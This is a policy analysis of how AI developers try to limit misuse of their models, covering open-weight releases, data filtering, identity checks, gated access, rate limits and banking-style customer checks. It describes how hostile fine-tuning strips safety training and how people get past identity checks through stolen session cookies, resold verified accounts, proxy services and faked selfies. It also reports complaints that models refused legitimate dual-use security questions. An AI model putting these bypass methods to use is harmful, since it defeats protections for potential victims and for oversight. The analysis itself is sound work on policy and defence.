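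The FAR.AI result concerns refusals, and no independent test of the filtering seems to have appeared by early December. Outsiders do not have the unfiltered version for comparison, but they could fine-tune the published one on security material and see how quickly its exploit scores rise. K3.1 Pro uses about 104 billion of its weights at a time, 15 times as many as the *Deep Ignorance* models have in total. The attack that cost about $100 in that study would therefore cost about $1,500 in computation on K3.1 Pro, plus the cost of enough machines to hold the model. A criminal group could easily afford that, but nobody knows whether the same amount of text would be enough.

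### gpt-oss and the worst case

OpenAI tested hostile fine-tuning before it published gpt-oss in August 2025. Wallace and colleagues simulated a skilled, well-funded attacker by using reinforcement learning to make the larger gpt-oss model as capable as they could at hacking challenges and at biology, for which it had a web browser. The resulting model still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had placed below its "High" risk level in both fields. It may have been slightly better at biology than other open models. OpenAI considered these results when it decided to publish.

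A test like this is a much better basis for a decision than a refusal rate, because it measures what an attacker could end up with. Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported such a test before release. However, the result was reassuring because the model's ability was limited, and there was little sign that the filter had contributed. The result may also become out of date as attackers get better training data and software tools, and OpenAI could not then withdraw the model.

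Casper and colleagues also examined the documentation for ten of the most downloaded open-weight model families of 2025, each from a different developer. Six mentioned selecting training data for safety, some in no more than three sentences. None described training the model to resist tampering, releasing it in stages or tracing copies. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that developers may do more than they report, but outsiders cannot credit them for measures they do not document.

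### What Meta published and what it kept

Meta built its reputation in AI partly by publishing model weights. In July 2025 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that the company would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" (Fortune, 2025), and Meta later kept its Muse Spark models closed. It changed direction in August 2026, when it published a less powerful model called Muse Glimmer and promised to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks (Ars Technica, *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot*, 2026).

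Meta kept that promise on 15 October, when it published version 1.2 as Muse Spark Open. By then it had a newer version, 1.3, but in September it had declined to say whether it planned to publish it, according to *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026). Meta has kept its more advanced model, Muse Wonder, closed. Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, cited security and performance as reasons, according to *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026).

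Meta keeps Muse Wonder on its own computers, so it can use every safeguard that publishing the weights would remove. This also stops other companies from hosting the model and competing on price, so the decision is weak evidence of how much Meta worries about misuse.

Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes extra safety training after the main training and reports that the model met the company's internal thresholds for the most severe risks. Hostile fine-tuning removes this kind of safety training. The same announcement encourages customers to fine-tune the model and recommends software for doing so. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) describes that software as also supporting reinforcement learning. Meta mentioned neither data filtering nor a test of the model after hostile fine-tuning. Without such a test,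 the threshold results may apply only to the model that honest customers will use.

### Gated downloads and licences

A developer can require people to identify themselves before they download the weights, but the restriction lasts only until one of them shares a copy. In February 2023 Meta offered its first LLaMA model to approved researchers only, and about a week later someone posted the weights online. Casper and colleagues see more value in gated access as a temporary stage, during which a developer can watch how a small group uses the model and change its plans. Moonshot's hosted service could have served a similar purpose for K3.1 Pro, but at launch the company announced a deadline for publishing the weights that left it less than two weeks to observe how people used the model.

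A licence sets conditions on what people may do with a model they have downloaded. OpenAI released gpt-oss under Apache 2.0, a standard licence that lets anyone use, modify and sell the model. Moonshot AI's download page, *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, indicates that the company wrote its own licence for K3.1 Pro. Meta's licence for Muse Spark Open has "limited commercial terms", under which many developers can use the model for free.

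A developer can enforce a licence against an identifiable company with assets and a visible product, such as a hosting service that has not paid. A licence does little against a thief, who is already breaking the law and whom the developer cannot identify. The enforceable terms therefore tend to protect the developer's revenue. But a licence could also require hosting companies to run classifiers or verify customers who want help with exploits. This would restore some protection for models that few people can run at home, although it would be hard to enforce against a host in a country whose courts ignored the licence.

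Enforcement also depends on recognising the model. Developers can hide an identifying pattern, or watermark, in the weights, but current watermarks can become undetectable after fine-tuning or compression. Researchers can test whether one model descends from another, but checking every model on Hugging Face would take millions of comparisons.

### The case for publishing

Open weights let outsiders study a model directly. Casper and colleagues cite independent safety research on DeepSeek R1, which performed nearly as well as the best closed models of its time. A downloaded copy also stays the same from one test to the next, whereas Google appears to have changed Gemini 3.1 Pro's safeguards between two rounds of testing for *BioTIER*.

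Moonshot argues that open models help organisations secure their own software, including neglected old systems. An engineer could test her repair without anyone's approval, which matters most to people who cannot pass an identity check or who live in places that developers exclude. But a thief would get the same help, and the owners of neglected systems are probably the least likely to use it. The defensive benefit therefore depends on how quickly people find and repair flaws once the model is available.

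Privacy is a stronger argument for publishing weights. Someone who runs a model at home doesn't have to show a company their passport or leave conversations on its computers. Publication therefore avoids the main objections to identity checks and monitoring, because it removes both.

Open weights also limit the power of the largest AI companies, because customers can choose another host or run the model themselves. eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against ‘Closed’ AI* describes an essay in which Zuckerberg argued against letting a small group of companies or governments control advanced AI. Meta has a commercial interest in this view, since its competitors make their money from closed models, but the view could still be right.

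These benefits apply to almost every legitimate use, so they make a good case for publishing most models. The case is weakest for a model that would give attackers much more help than they can already get. Withholding such a model may only delay attackers. In an analysis reported by The Decoder, the UK institute put open models four to seven months behind the leading closed ones. It also warned that the growing hacking ability of open models creates "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

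### Protection or adoption

Filtering suits a developer that wants as many people as possible to build on its model, since few of them will notice the filtering. The developer also has little to gain from adding other safeguards, because victims will struggle to trace an attack to its model without records of use. In the cost model, s would be even smaller than for a hosted service.

However, filtering is also the only safeguard in the model that has much chance of lasting after publication, so a developer that cared only about victims would choose it too. The amount of useful ability the developer was willing to give up is better evidence of its motives.

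If Moonshot's test is sound, the company gave up some of the published model's ability to write exploits, which legitimate security professionals would also have wanted. It also published a comparison that made its own filter look modest. But it stopped while the model could still solve four in five exploit tasks and, by Moonshot's own figures, came within a point of Claude Opus 5.5 on a general programming test. Moonshot could have cut more, started earlier or kept the model on its own service. Its choices suggest that it wanted to reduce misuse without losing programmers. It may also have been responding to possible regulation, since the previous week China had proposed export controls on AI tools for creating malware and finding software flaws.

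The other two releases show less sign of a sacrifice. OpenAI's filter appears to have reduced gpt-oss's ability in biology only a little. Meta reported strong safeguards for Muse Spark Open, but a model can score well on a refusal test and still have all its dangerous knowledge.

### What researchers have not solved

Casper and colleagues describe 16 open technical problems, including whether filtering can remove a model's ability to attack software without also removing its ability to defend it. K3.1 Pro offers only limited evidence on this because its filter left so much of the ability to attack in place.

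The worst case is also hard to estimate. The outcome of a fine-tuning attack depends on the data, the number of steps and many technical settings, and a model that withstands one version may fail against another. Attackers can also merge the model with others or alter its weights directly. Testing every combination would take too much computation, and developers have no agreed standard for which ones to try. A developer could therefore choose to test an attack that its model happens to survive.

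A developer might preserve some control through a partial release, publishing most of the model but keeping a few layers on its own computers. Users would have to connect to the company to run the whole model, so the company could check identities and close accounts. But attackers may be able to reconstruct the missing layers, and the model would be slower because it would have to contact the company for every word or part of a word it produced.

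Cryptography could one day let a developer prove that it had excluded certain data from training without revealing the data it used. Outsiders could then verify a claim like Moonshot's, at least about the training data. Producing such a proof for a model of this size currently takes far too much computation.

Casper and colleagues think private developers have only limited incentives to work on these problems. Tamper resistance in particular can make a model noticeably worse for customers, because the training methods that have withstood repeated fine-tuning have tended to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

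## Identity checks, gated access and rate limits

A developer that keeps a model's weights on its own computers can decide who uses the model and can change that decision later. It can therefore ask all users, including both the engineer and the thief, to identify themselves before the model responds.

### What happens during an identity check

Suppose the engineer asks for her exploit and the developer wants to verify her identity first. She photographs her passport. Software checks that the picture shows a type of document it recognises, then reads her name, her date of birth and the two lines of characters at the bottom of the page. Some of those characters are check digits, each of which the issuing office calculates by multiplying successive characters by 7, 3 and 1 in rotation, adding the results and keeping the last digit. The software repeats the calculation, which usually catches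 a misread number, but a competent forger passes this check because the formula is public. Most modern passports also contain a chip with the issuing government's digital signature, which is far harder to forge, though not every phone or verification service can read the chip.

Next she takes a live selfie. The software may ask her to turn her head, or look for signs that the camera is pointing at a photograph, a mask or a screen. It then converts her face and the passport photo into two lists of numbers and measures how similar they are. As with a classifier, someone has to set a threshold for accepting a match. A threshold that wrongly rejected 1 per cent of genuine passport holders would turn away 100,000 out of 10 million. A looser threshold would accept more people carrying someone else's passport.

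A match shows only that she is probably the person in the passport. The developer may also check her name and date of birth against government sanctions lists. A common name can produce a false match, which a member of staff then has to resolve. To confirm her job, the developer can send a code to her work email address and look up her employer in a business register. It may also ask who owns the company. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), a proposed American rule for cloud computing companies, would count as an owner anyone who exercises substantial control over a business customer or owns at least 25 per cent of it. Five partners with equal shares would each own 20 per cent, so none would meet the ownership threshold.

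The developer then approves the engineer, rejects her or passes the case to a human reviewer. Under the bureau's proposal, each company would have had to decide in advance what to do when it could not verify someone. It could, for example, refuse the account or watch it more closely while the customer tried again. For two years, it would have had to keep a description of the documents it relied on. It would also have needed an appeal process for legitimate customers who failed the check and for people who discovered that a fraudster had opened an account in their name.

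### What an identity adds to a filter

Identity checks may deter people from seeking help with a crime by raising their risk of being identified, although a passport doesn't reveal anyone's intentions. The checks probably work best on people who are inexperienced or undecided, since a professional criminal with a stolen passport has less to fear.

An identity check also makes a ban more expensive to evade. A banned user who could otherwise open another account in a minute or two with a new email address now needs another identity. If a verified account costs him $50 and the developer bans him every week, he will spend $2,600 a year. A gang that extorts money from hospitals could easily afford that, but a spammer who earns a few dollars from each account would have to stop. The developer could make bans more effective by keeping a template of each banned user's face and rejecting anyone who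 matches it, but this would mean storing the data that customers least want it to keep.

After an attack, investigators can ask the developer who held the account. The developer's records may identify the attacker, or only the person whose stolen passport the attacker used. These records could push the developer's incentives in either direction. They would make it easier for victims to trace an attack to a particular model and sue, which would make the developer bear more of the harm, but the developer could also cite the identity check as evidence that it had taken reasonable care.

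Verified facts are also better evidence than claims typed into a conversation. In the earlier example, one in 1,000 people who asked for an exploit was a criminal, and a claim to have permission became worthless once criminals learned to make it. Suppose the developer verifies where people work, and 90 per cent of the professionals but only 5 per cent of the criminals pass. Then about one in 18,000 people who pass is a criminal. Criminals will learn to fake jobs too, but that takes more effort than typing a sentence. The developer can also fit permissions to the person. It could let the engineer attack her own company's website but no one else's, and answer a virologist's questions about viruses without giving her exploits.

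### How gated access works

Gated access usually begins with an application. The applicant explains who they are, where they work, what they plan to do and how they will protect the account. A reviewer checks these claims and decides whether to approve the applicant for a particular model or subject. The developer can withdraw approval later. An applicant's employer can do some of the checking. Many universities have committees that review hazardous experiments, so a developer could ask a university to vouch for its virologists instead of judging their research itself.

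Much of the protection from gated access comes from keeping the group small. Suppose one user in a million would misuse a certain capability. If the developer offers it to 20 million people, about 20 of them will misuse it. If it approves 5,000 people who are no more honest than average, the expected number falls to 0.005. Malicious people would probably apply more eagerly than others, so the true number would be higher and the reviewer would still have to look for them. Almost 20 million people also lose the capability, though only about 20 would have misused it.

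Vetting can also fail. The FBI concluded that a scientist at a US Army biodefence laboratory sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001, although a scientific review later found that the laboratory evidence alone was not enough to establish where the anthrax came from. An approved account is more valuable to a thief than an ordinary one, so the developer has to protect it better, for example with a hardware key.

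Applications also take time. The engineer may need her exploit on the day someone announces the flaw, because attackers will start looking for unrepaired sites at once. If approval takes a week, it will come too late unless she applied beforehand. Independent researchers, volunteers who maintain free software and others without a well-known employer are likely to wait longest.

### How rate limits work

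A common kind of rate limit gives each account an allowance that refills steadily. If the allowance holds B requests and refills at r requests an hour, the most that an account can send in T hours is

B + rT

An account with an allowance of 100 requests that refills at 10 an hour can send at most 340 requests in a day, and most people would never notice the limit.

Suppose a rival company wants to copy the model by training its own on a million of the model's answers. Collecting them through one account would take more than 11 years. With 1,000 accounts, each would need to collect only 1,000 answers, and the job would take less than four days. The limit's effectiveness therefore depends on how well the developer stops one customer from opening many accounts, and an identity check is one way to do that.

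A rate limit does not prevent a single dangerous answer. A thief needs only one working exploit, which may take a handful of requests. Someone who splits a question about altering a virus into dozens of innocent-looking ones would still stay within a limit of 100 requests. A developer could set a much lower limit for sensitive subjects, but only if it could recognise which requests concerned them.

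### Know-your-customer rules in banking

The term "know your customer" comes from banking. The US Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 made banks keep records and report large cash transactions so investigators could follow criminal money. After the September 2001 terrorist attacks, Congress also made banks verify the identity of anyone opening an account. Since 2018, banks have also had to identify the people who own or control many of their business customers.

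Banks check their customers because the law requires it. In 2024 TD Bank pleaded guilty to American charges over its money-laundering controls and agreed to pay about $3 billion. A large enough fine gives a bank a reason to check its customers even if their crimes do the bank no harm. The law also covers the bank's competitors, so it loses few customers by checking. An AI developer that adds a check voluntarily faces no fine for leaving it out, and can lose customers to competitors that don't have one.

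Governments are still adjusting these rules. KPMG (2026) describes a July proposal on customer identification by issuers of stablecoins, digital tokens designed to hold a steady value. In November the US Treasury proposed making permanent an exemption that spares banks from identifying a company's owners again whenever the company opens another account, according to Newsroom America's *FinCEN Proposes Rule to Strengthen Customer Due Diligence Requirements* (2026).

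Identity checks can be expensive. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), a trade group for web hosting and cloud companies, cites a 2022 survey in which banks reported that each customer review cost between $500 and $4,500 and took between 31 and 210 days. Almost all of the banks had at least 500 full-time staff working on these reviews. Reviews that take months presumably concern companies with complicated ownership, so they are a poor guide to the cost of checking one person's passport, for which Stripe charges $1.50. They may be more useful for estimating the cost of vetting a business that wants to use a model for sensitive work.

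The effect on crime is harder to establish, and the available estimates are discouraging. In 2011 the UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated that authorities seized less than 1 per cent of the criminal money passing through the financial system, and probably about 0.2 per cent. Ronald Pol's *Anti-money laundering* (2020) estimated that banks and other businesses spent over a hundred times as much on compliance as governments recovered from criminals. These figures leave out crimes that the rules deterred and convictions that bank records made possible, and nobody can observe how much laundering there would be without the rules.

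Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman tested compliance for their book *Global Shell Games* (2014) by posing as customers and emailing thousands of firms around the world that set up companies for clients. Nearly half of those that replied did not ask for adequate identification, and more than a fifth asked for none. Many of the firms were in countries that had formally adopted the international standard, so a legal duty does not guarantee a competent check.

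An identity check that catches people only after months of use would prevent less harm at an AI developer than at a bank. Laundering usually takes many transactions, so a bank that accepts a criminal by mistake may still notice a suspicious pattern and freeze the money. An AI developer cannot take back an exploit that its model has already given to a user.

### The proposal to identify cloud customers

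A company that rents out computers could also check a thief's identity before he runs an open-weight model on one. The American government became interested in such checks because foreign hackers were renting servers in the United States and attacking from them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Deterring the Abuse of U.S. IaaS Products* describes how they open, use and abandon accounts before anyone can investigate. In January 2021 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to propose identity checks on foreign customers, and in October 2023 President Biden added duties concerning AI.

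The department's proposal, published in January 2024, would have required cloud companies to collect every new customer's name, address, payment details, email address, telephone number and internet address, and to verify the identity of foreign customers. The department left out national identity numbers because it considered them too burdensome to verify. Companies would also have had to report any foreign customer who trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. A company could have avoided the identity checks by showing that it had a good programme of its own for preventing abuse.

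The Bureau of Industry and Security expected each check to take 20 minutes of staff time and estimated the total cost to industry at between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year. The range was so wide mainly because nobody knew how many companies the rule would cover. The bureau said it lacked the data to estimate the benefits precisely.

The Internet Infrastructure Coalition objected that a company can't tell who is foreign without checking everyone, because a foreign hacker can claim to be American. This seems right, and the bureau asked whether the information it planned to collect would be enough to tell foreign and American customers apart. The coalition also said that a smaller company might need a year of engineering work and more than $1 million to set up the checks, and that customers would move to foreign competitors. It compared the department's estimate of $39 per check with the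 thousands of dollars that banks spend. This comparison is less convincing, because most people who rent a server don't have a multinational's ownership structure.

Critics also doubted that the checks would work. ITIF complained in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) that the public still had little information about the threat. According to The CyberWire, the president's National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee had already concluded that the requirement "would be unlikely to decrease" abuse by foreign attackers. The committee expected attackers to buy stolen identities or move to uncooperative companies abroad. Its members are telecommunications and technology executives, and some of their companies would have had to carry out the checks. Their prediction about criminals is still plausible, but they made it without having seen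 a rigorous study of the alternatives.

President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025 but left his own 2021 order in place. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) described the status of cloud identity checks in March 2026 as "in flux". The department does not appear to have finalised the proposed rule by early December.

The US government has used export controls to restrict who can rent computing power in the cloud. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains a rule that took effect on 19 November. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if they know that it will provide significant computing power to companies with headquarters in China and certain other countries. The threshold is roughly the computing power of 750 Nvidia H100 chips. Data centres therefore have a strong reason to find out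 who ultimately owns their large customers. But the rule does not help to identify someone running a stolen model, because even the largest open-weight models can run on far fewer chips.

### The debate over identifying AI users

Supporters of identity checks for AI generally want them only for dangerous capabilities. Google DeepMind's 2025 approach to safety, by Shah and colleagues, recommends limiting such capabilities to vetted users and uses, so that fewer people can look for weaknesses in the other safeguards. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, treats AI that could help terrorists as a non-proliferation problem, like the materials for nuclear weapons. It favours customer checks so that legitimate researchers can still get sensitive help, such as expert advice on virology.

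Opponents of identity checks worry first about privacy. People ask chatbots about their illnesses, debts and marriages, and some would stop if they had to show a passport. Limiting the checks to risky subjects answers most of this objection, because few queries would then require identification. Paying customers have usually already given the developer a name and card number. However, a list of people who asked about pathogens or exploits may be more sensitive than a list of everyone who uses a chatbot. A developer could reduce this risk by having a separate company perform the check and report only whether the user passed, or by accepting a digital credential that proves a fact about someone without revealing who they are.

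A database of passports is also a target for thieves. In October 2025 the messaging service Discord said that a breach at a contractor might have exposed the identity documents of about 70,000 users, many of whom had sent them to appeal a decision about their age. The best protection is to delete the images as soon as the check ends and keep only the result. But a developer that does this can't recognise the face of a banned user who returns, and has less to give investigators.

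Other people cannot pass a check at all. The World Bank has estimated that about 850 million people have no official identification, and many more have documents that a given developer does not accept. Developers could check identity only for risky capabilities, so that someone without a passport can still use the model for almost everything. They could also accept a reference from an employer or university. Neither measure would do much for a former virologist who is now a refugee with no papers or institution, even though she might have as good a reason for her questions as anyone.

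The hardest objection to answer concerns governments, which can demand records from a developer. Dissidents and journalists are among those with most to fear from this. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition raised the same concern about people living under repressive governments who rely on private internet services. Governments may also find new uses for existing checks. According to WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026), the November changes to American banking rules also concern immigration status, although the rules' original purpose was to trace criminal money. Curl and Rozenshtein warn that officials with broad power to cut off cloud services could use it against companies that the governing party dislikes.

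Supporters of identity checks can reply that developers already hold conversations that governments can demand, often linked to a payment card, so a check adds only a more reliable name. They can also propose safeguards, such as requiring governments to get a court order and deleting records after a fixed period. These would help where courts are independent, but elsewhere the only dependable protection is for the developer not to have the records.

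### The trade in accounts

Critics also argue that the checks would inconvenience honest people while criminals paid to get around them. InfoStealers' *The Pulling of Mythos Offline* made this case in June 2026, after American export controls had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models. The blog predicted that developers would introduce bank-style checks.

The blog describes several ways to get past identity checks. One is to steal a session cookie, a small file that a browser stores so that a customer doesn't have to log in again on every page. Malicious software on the customer's computer can copy the cookie, and a thief who loads it into his own browser appears to be that customer, who may have passed an identity check long ago. Criminals also sell accounts they have already verified using stolen documents or recruits who lend their names. Some offer fake video of a face to defeat a live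 selfie check.

The blog InfoStealers found more than 30,000 stolen corporate logins related to OpenAI. It did not report how many still worked or belonged to people who had passed an identity check. The company that owns the blog sells protection against this kind of theft, so it has an interest in making the problem look large. Still, the methods are familiar from banking and cryptocurrency, and there is little reason to think they would fail against AI developers.

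A buyer may not even need his own account. Okta, which sells software for managing logins, investigated services that resell access to AI models. The reseller collects many accounts and passes each customer's requests through one of them, so the developer sees the reseller's account and not the person asking. One service, Poison Claude, exploited the free credit that cloud companies offer new customers, so it could charge 5 to 15 per cent of the official price. A mistake in its website revealed 881 users. Chinese-language services appear to be much larger, partly because American developers do not offer their models in China.

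Okta's findings are evidence of demand for cheap and anonymous access, but they do not show that identity checks fail. The resellers seem to have relied mainly on sign-ups that required little proof of identity. The two services that Okta examined most closely also sold general models such as Opus 4.8. Okta did not report that anyone was selling access reserved for vetted users. If every free trial had required a passport and a selfie, Poison Claude would have had to buy identities, and its prices would probably have risen.

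Buyers also take risks. A reseller can read everything that passes through its service, and may sell the conversations or secretly substitute a cheaper model. One seller who offered accounts on an AI video service for $40 had a history of cheating customers. Someone who wanted help with a biological weapon would have to reveal this to a criminal he did not know. The developer's refusals and classifiers would still apply to his requests, because the reseller only passes them on.

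Developers can also make a stolen or borrowed account less useful by checking identity again before a risky request. Like the German banks that ask for a second proof only before a transfer, a developer could ask for a new selfie when an account first requests an exploit and compare it with the face from the original check. A thief with a stolen cookie would then need a convincing fake of the real customer's face. A reseller would have to find the original account holder whenever one of its anonymous customers triggered the check, which would be difficult hundreds of times a day.

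This would not stop someone who verified an account in his own name and lent it to a friend, or a government that could issue genuine passports to its own hackers. It would also interrupt the engineer whenever she needed an exploit. She might accept a ten-second selfie once a month, but if a developer asked for one every hour, she would probably switch to a competitor.

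## Where developers have accepted friction, and why

Between April 2025 and November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic asked some customers for identity documents and reserved their most permissive hacking models for approved organisations. Anthropic also paused the public release of new models. These measures seem to contradict the claim that private incentives favour safeguards users do not notice, but whether they do depends on how many people each measure affected, what those people could do before, and whose losses the developer was trying to prevent.

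### Who meets which safeguard

Developers' safety frameworks, which set out how they will manage severe risks, contain surprisingly little about where they accept friction for users, or why. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest, at 34 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. Most frameworks used phrases like "may consider" for actions as significant as pausing development. Several measured risk relative to competitors, which would let a developer relax its safeguards when its rivals did. The scores reflect what companies wrote, and their conduct may be better or worse. Help pages and product announcements are a more useful guide to what customers encounter.

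| Developer | Safeguards for every user | Safeguards for some users only |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Refusal training, classifiers, monitoring | Identity checks for organisations that connect their own software to certain models; age checks for adults whom its software mistakes for minors; approval for security work |
| Anthropic | Refusal training, monitoring, classifiers on its strongest public models | Photo ID, and sometimes a selfie, for certain accounts and capabilities; business checks; approval for Mythos models |
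| Google | Safety training; on Gemini 3.1 Pro, filters outside the model | Age checks for adults whom its software mistakes for minors; approval for an experimental security model in 2025 |
| Meta (Muse Spark Open) | Safety training, until someone fine-tunes it away | Whatever checks a hosting company adds |
| Moonshot (Kimi K3.1 Pro) | Refusal training; partial filtering of security data | Whatever checks a hosting company adds |

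None of the five requires every user to show a passport. The safeguards that apply to everyone check the content of requests or shape the model itself, while most of those that check the person apply to small groups. This fits the claim about how widely developers use each kind of safeguard, but a developer that cared only about victims might well make a similar choice, as the worked example showed.

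### Checks that unlock and checks that restrict

An identity check can unlock an answer that the developer would otherwise refuse, or restrict an answer that anyone could previously get. Both kinds require the same effort from the user, such as photographing a passport. Wybitul considers an unlocking check a clear gain for legitimate users and thinks it need not reduce safety, because the developer can make it strict enough to deter the great majority of attackers. A restricting check, however, makes the product less useful even when it works perfectly.

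Suppose refusals would drive away 5 per cent of 100,000 security professionals, each worth $60 a year in margin, and checking the identity of all 100,000 at $2 each would persuade everyone to stay. The checks would cost $200,000 and save $300,000 in margin in the first year alone, making d negative in the cost model's formula. The developer would profit even if the checks prevented no harm, so an unlocking check is poor evidence that a company will accept friction to protect strangers.

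The gain for users is less certain than Wybitul suggests, because the developer also decides what to refuse. A company that lets verified customers bypass its refusals may become more willing to refuse everyone else. Someone without a passport would then face more refusals than if the check had never existed.

Wybitul favours restrictive checks on questions about pathogen biology. Even a crude system that required verification for every such question would affect at most 0.85 per cent of queries, by the estimate given earlier. He thinks this small inconvenience is justified, citing research in which leading models had more practical knowledge than 94 per cent of expert virologists.

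A developer might worry more about the share of users affected. If these questions were spread evenly, someone who asked 100 questions of any kind would have a 57 per cent chance of encountering the check at least once. The questions are probably concentrated among biologists and students, so the true figure should be much lower. Wybitul suggests that developers measure a check's downsides by introducing it for some users first. None of the developers in the table appears to have announced a check on all pathogen questions.

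Wybitul also predicted that access controls would make more commercial sense as models' specialist knowledge became more valuable to professionals. OpenAI's treatment of computer security in 2026 largely matches this prediction.

### Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI introduced refusals before it offered users a way to reduce them. According to its *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), the company began safety training specific to computer security with GPT-5.2 and added further safeguards with GPT-5.3-Codex. It launched Trusted Access for Cyber alongside GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026. Individuals could meet fewer refusals by verifying their identity through an automated process, and a limited set of organisations could get more permissive models. OpenAI also promised $10 million in credits for defensive work.

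On 14 April OpenAI said it was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It added higher tiers of access, and the top tier included GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that refused fewer requests and could help analyse compiled software without its source code. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* reported that some of OpenAI's security partners had complained that earlier models sometimes refused dual-use questions.

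OpenAI presents the programme as a way to reduce friction, and it did so for these partners because the check unlocked work that its own safeguards had blocked. OpenAI also argued that objective criteria such as identity checks would save it from "arbitrarily deciding who gets access". But it kept some friction that customers would rather avoid. For example, it warned that it might limit the use of permissive models under arrangements that prevent it from keeping records of requests.

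The programme is now called Daybreak Access. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* (2026) reported on 10 August that OpenAI had added two tiers, Blue and Red. Both require approval. OpenAI's help page from late November shows that the stricter Red tier has become more important.

| Model | Without approval | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and earlier supported models | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
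| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the user's organisation has Red approval | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, with separate approval |

Individuals can apply for Blue but not for Red. An independent engineer who has passed the identity check and bought a hardware security key therefore faces the same safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra as a customer who has done neither. OpenAI says it is working to reduce refusals on Astra for Blue users, but for now it is withholding a better service from people who have already gone to considerable trouble to get it.

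The programme creates other friction for its users. OpenAI does not offer it in every region, and its support staff cannot overturn a failed verification or explain the checks behind it. Because of a technical fault in the verification process, the company removed access from some Blue users, who had to reapply with no guarantee of approval. OpenAI also says that a contract or purchase does not guarantee a business access. This is some evidence that the company is not just selling a premium version of its product.

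Ordinary users did not need Daybreak approval to use GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September. *Path to Astra* announced that the model was the first to meet the "Critical" cybersecurity threshold in OpenAI's safety framework. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* (Fried, 2026) reported that OpenAI still planned a broad release, with only a limited group of testers able to use the model's full power. For everyone else, OpenAI relied on stronger safeguards against harmful requests, which users would have had little reason to notice unless the safeguards affected their work.

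### Identity checks to stop copying

OpenAI had introduced a more restrictive check in April 2025, when it began asking organisations that connected their own software to its models to verify themselves before using some of the most advanced ones. A representative had to present a government ID from a supported country, and each ID could verify only one organisation every 90 days. OpenAI said a small minority of developers were deliberately breaking its rules.

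This check placed a new condition on access to new models. It applied to every customer who wanted them through this route, whatever subject they worked on, and did not unlock answers that the models would otherwise refuse. It is therefore one of the clearest cases of a developer adding friction for people it had no reason to suspect.

However, the check was poorly designed for stopping someone who wanted one dangerous answer, because subscribers could use o3, one of the models concerned, through ChatGPT without it. It was better suited to stopping rivals from using software to collect answers in bulk, which they need to do to copy a model. OpenAI also required verification before some customers could receive summaries of a model's reasoning, which are especially useful for copying it. Three months earlier, OpenAI had said it had evidence that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had trained on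 its models' answers.

Copying has remained a problem. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. The accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each, few enough that many could have passed for those of ordinary customers. OpenAI's *Security* page includes an article from 30 September 2026 about disrupting a coordinated campaign of the same kind.

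When a rival copies a developer's model, the developer bears most of the loss, so s in the cost model is close to 100 per cent. In the worked example, the developer would check everyone only if this prevented more than $500 million of harm to strangers, but the threshold would be little more than $50 million if the check prevented copying. A company can therefore accept substantial friction to protect its own business and reject the same friction when most of the benefit goes to other people.

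Developers also accept friction to prevent fraud, because they lose money directly when someone pays with a stolen card or opens hundreds of accounts to collect free credit. Identity checks adopted for this reason may also make misuse harder, but they are not evidence that the developer intended to protect the victims of misuse.

### Identity checks on Claude

Anthropic's checks on Claude users came to public attention in April 2026, and the company later revised its privacy policy to cover them, effective 8 July. Users complained, but the checks affected only a small subset of accounts. Anthropic says it uses them to prevent abuse, enforce its usage policies and comply with the law. It says users may face a check when they access certain capabilities, during "routine platform integrity checks" or as part of other safety and compliance measures.

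Anthropic's identity checks are hard to classify because they affect users differently. Showing a passport lets a user keep an account that Anthropic would otherwise ban, but a routine check restricts access that a subscriber already had. Anthropic has not published how many people fall into each group.

Businesses may have to give their legal name, address and registration number. This would help Anthropic enforce its September 2025 ban on companies under majority Chinese ownership, including those based outside China. It would also make it harder for a rival to use a false company name. Either reason could explain the requirement, even if Anthropic were not worried about a thief who wants an exploit.

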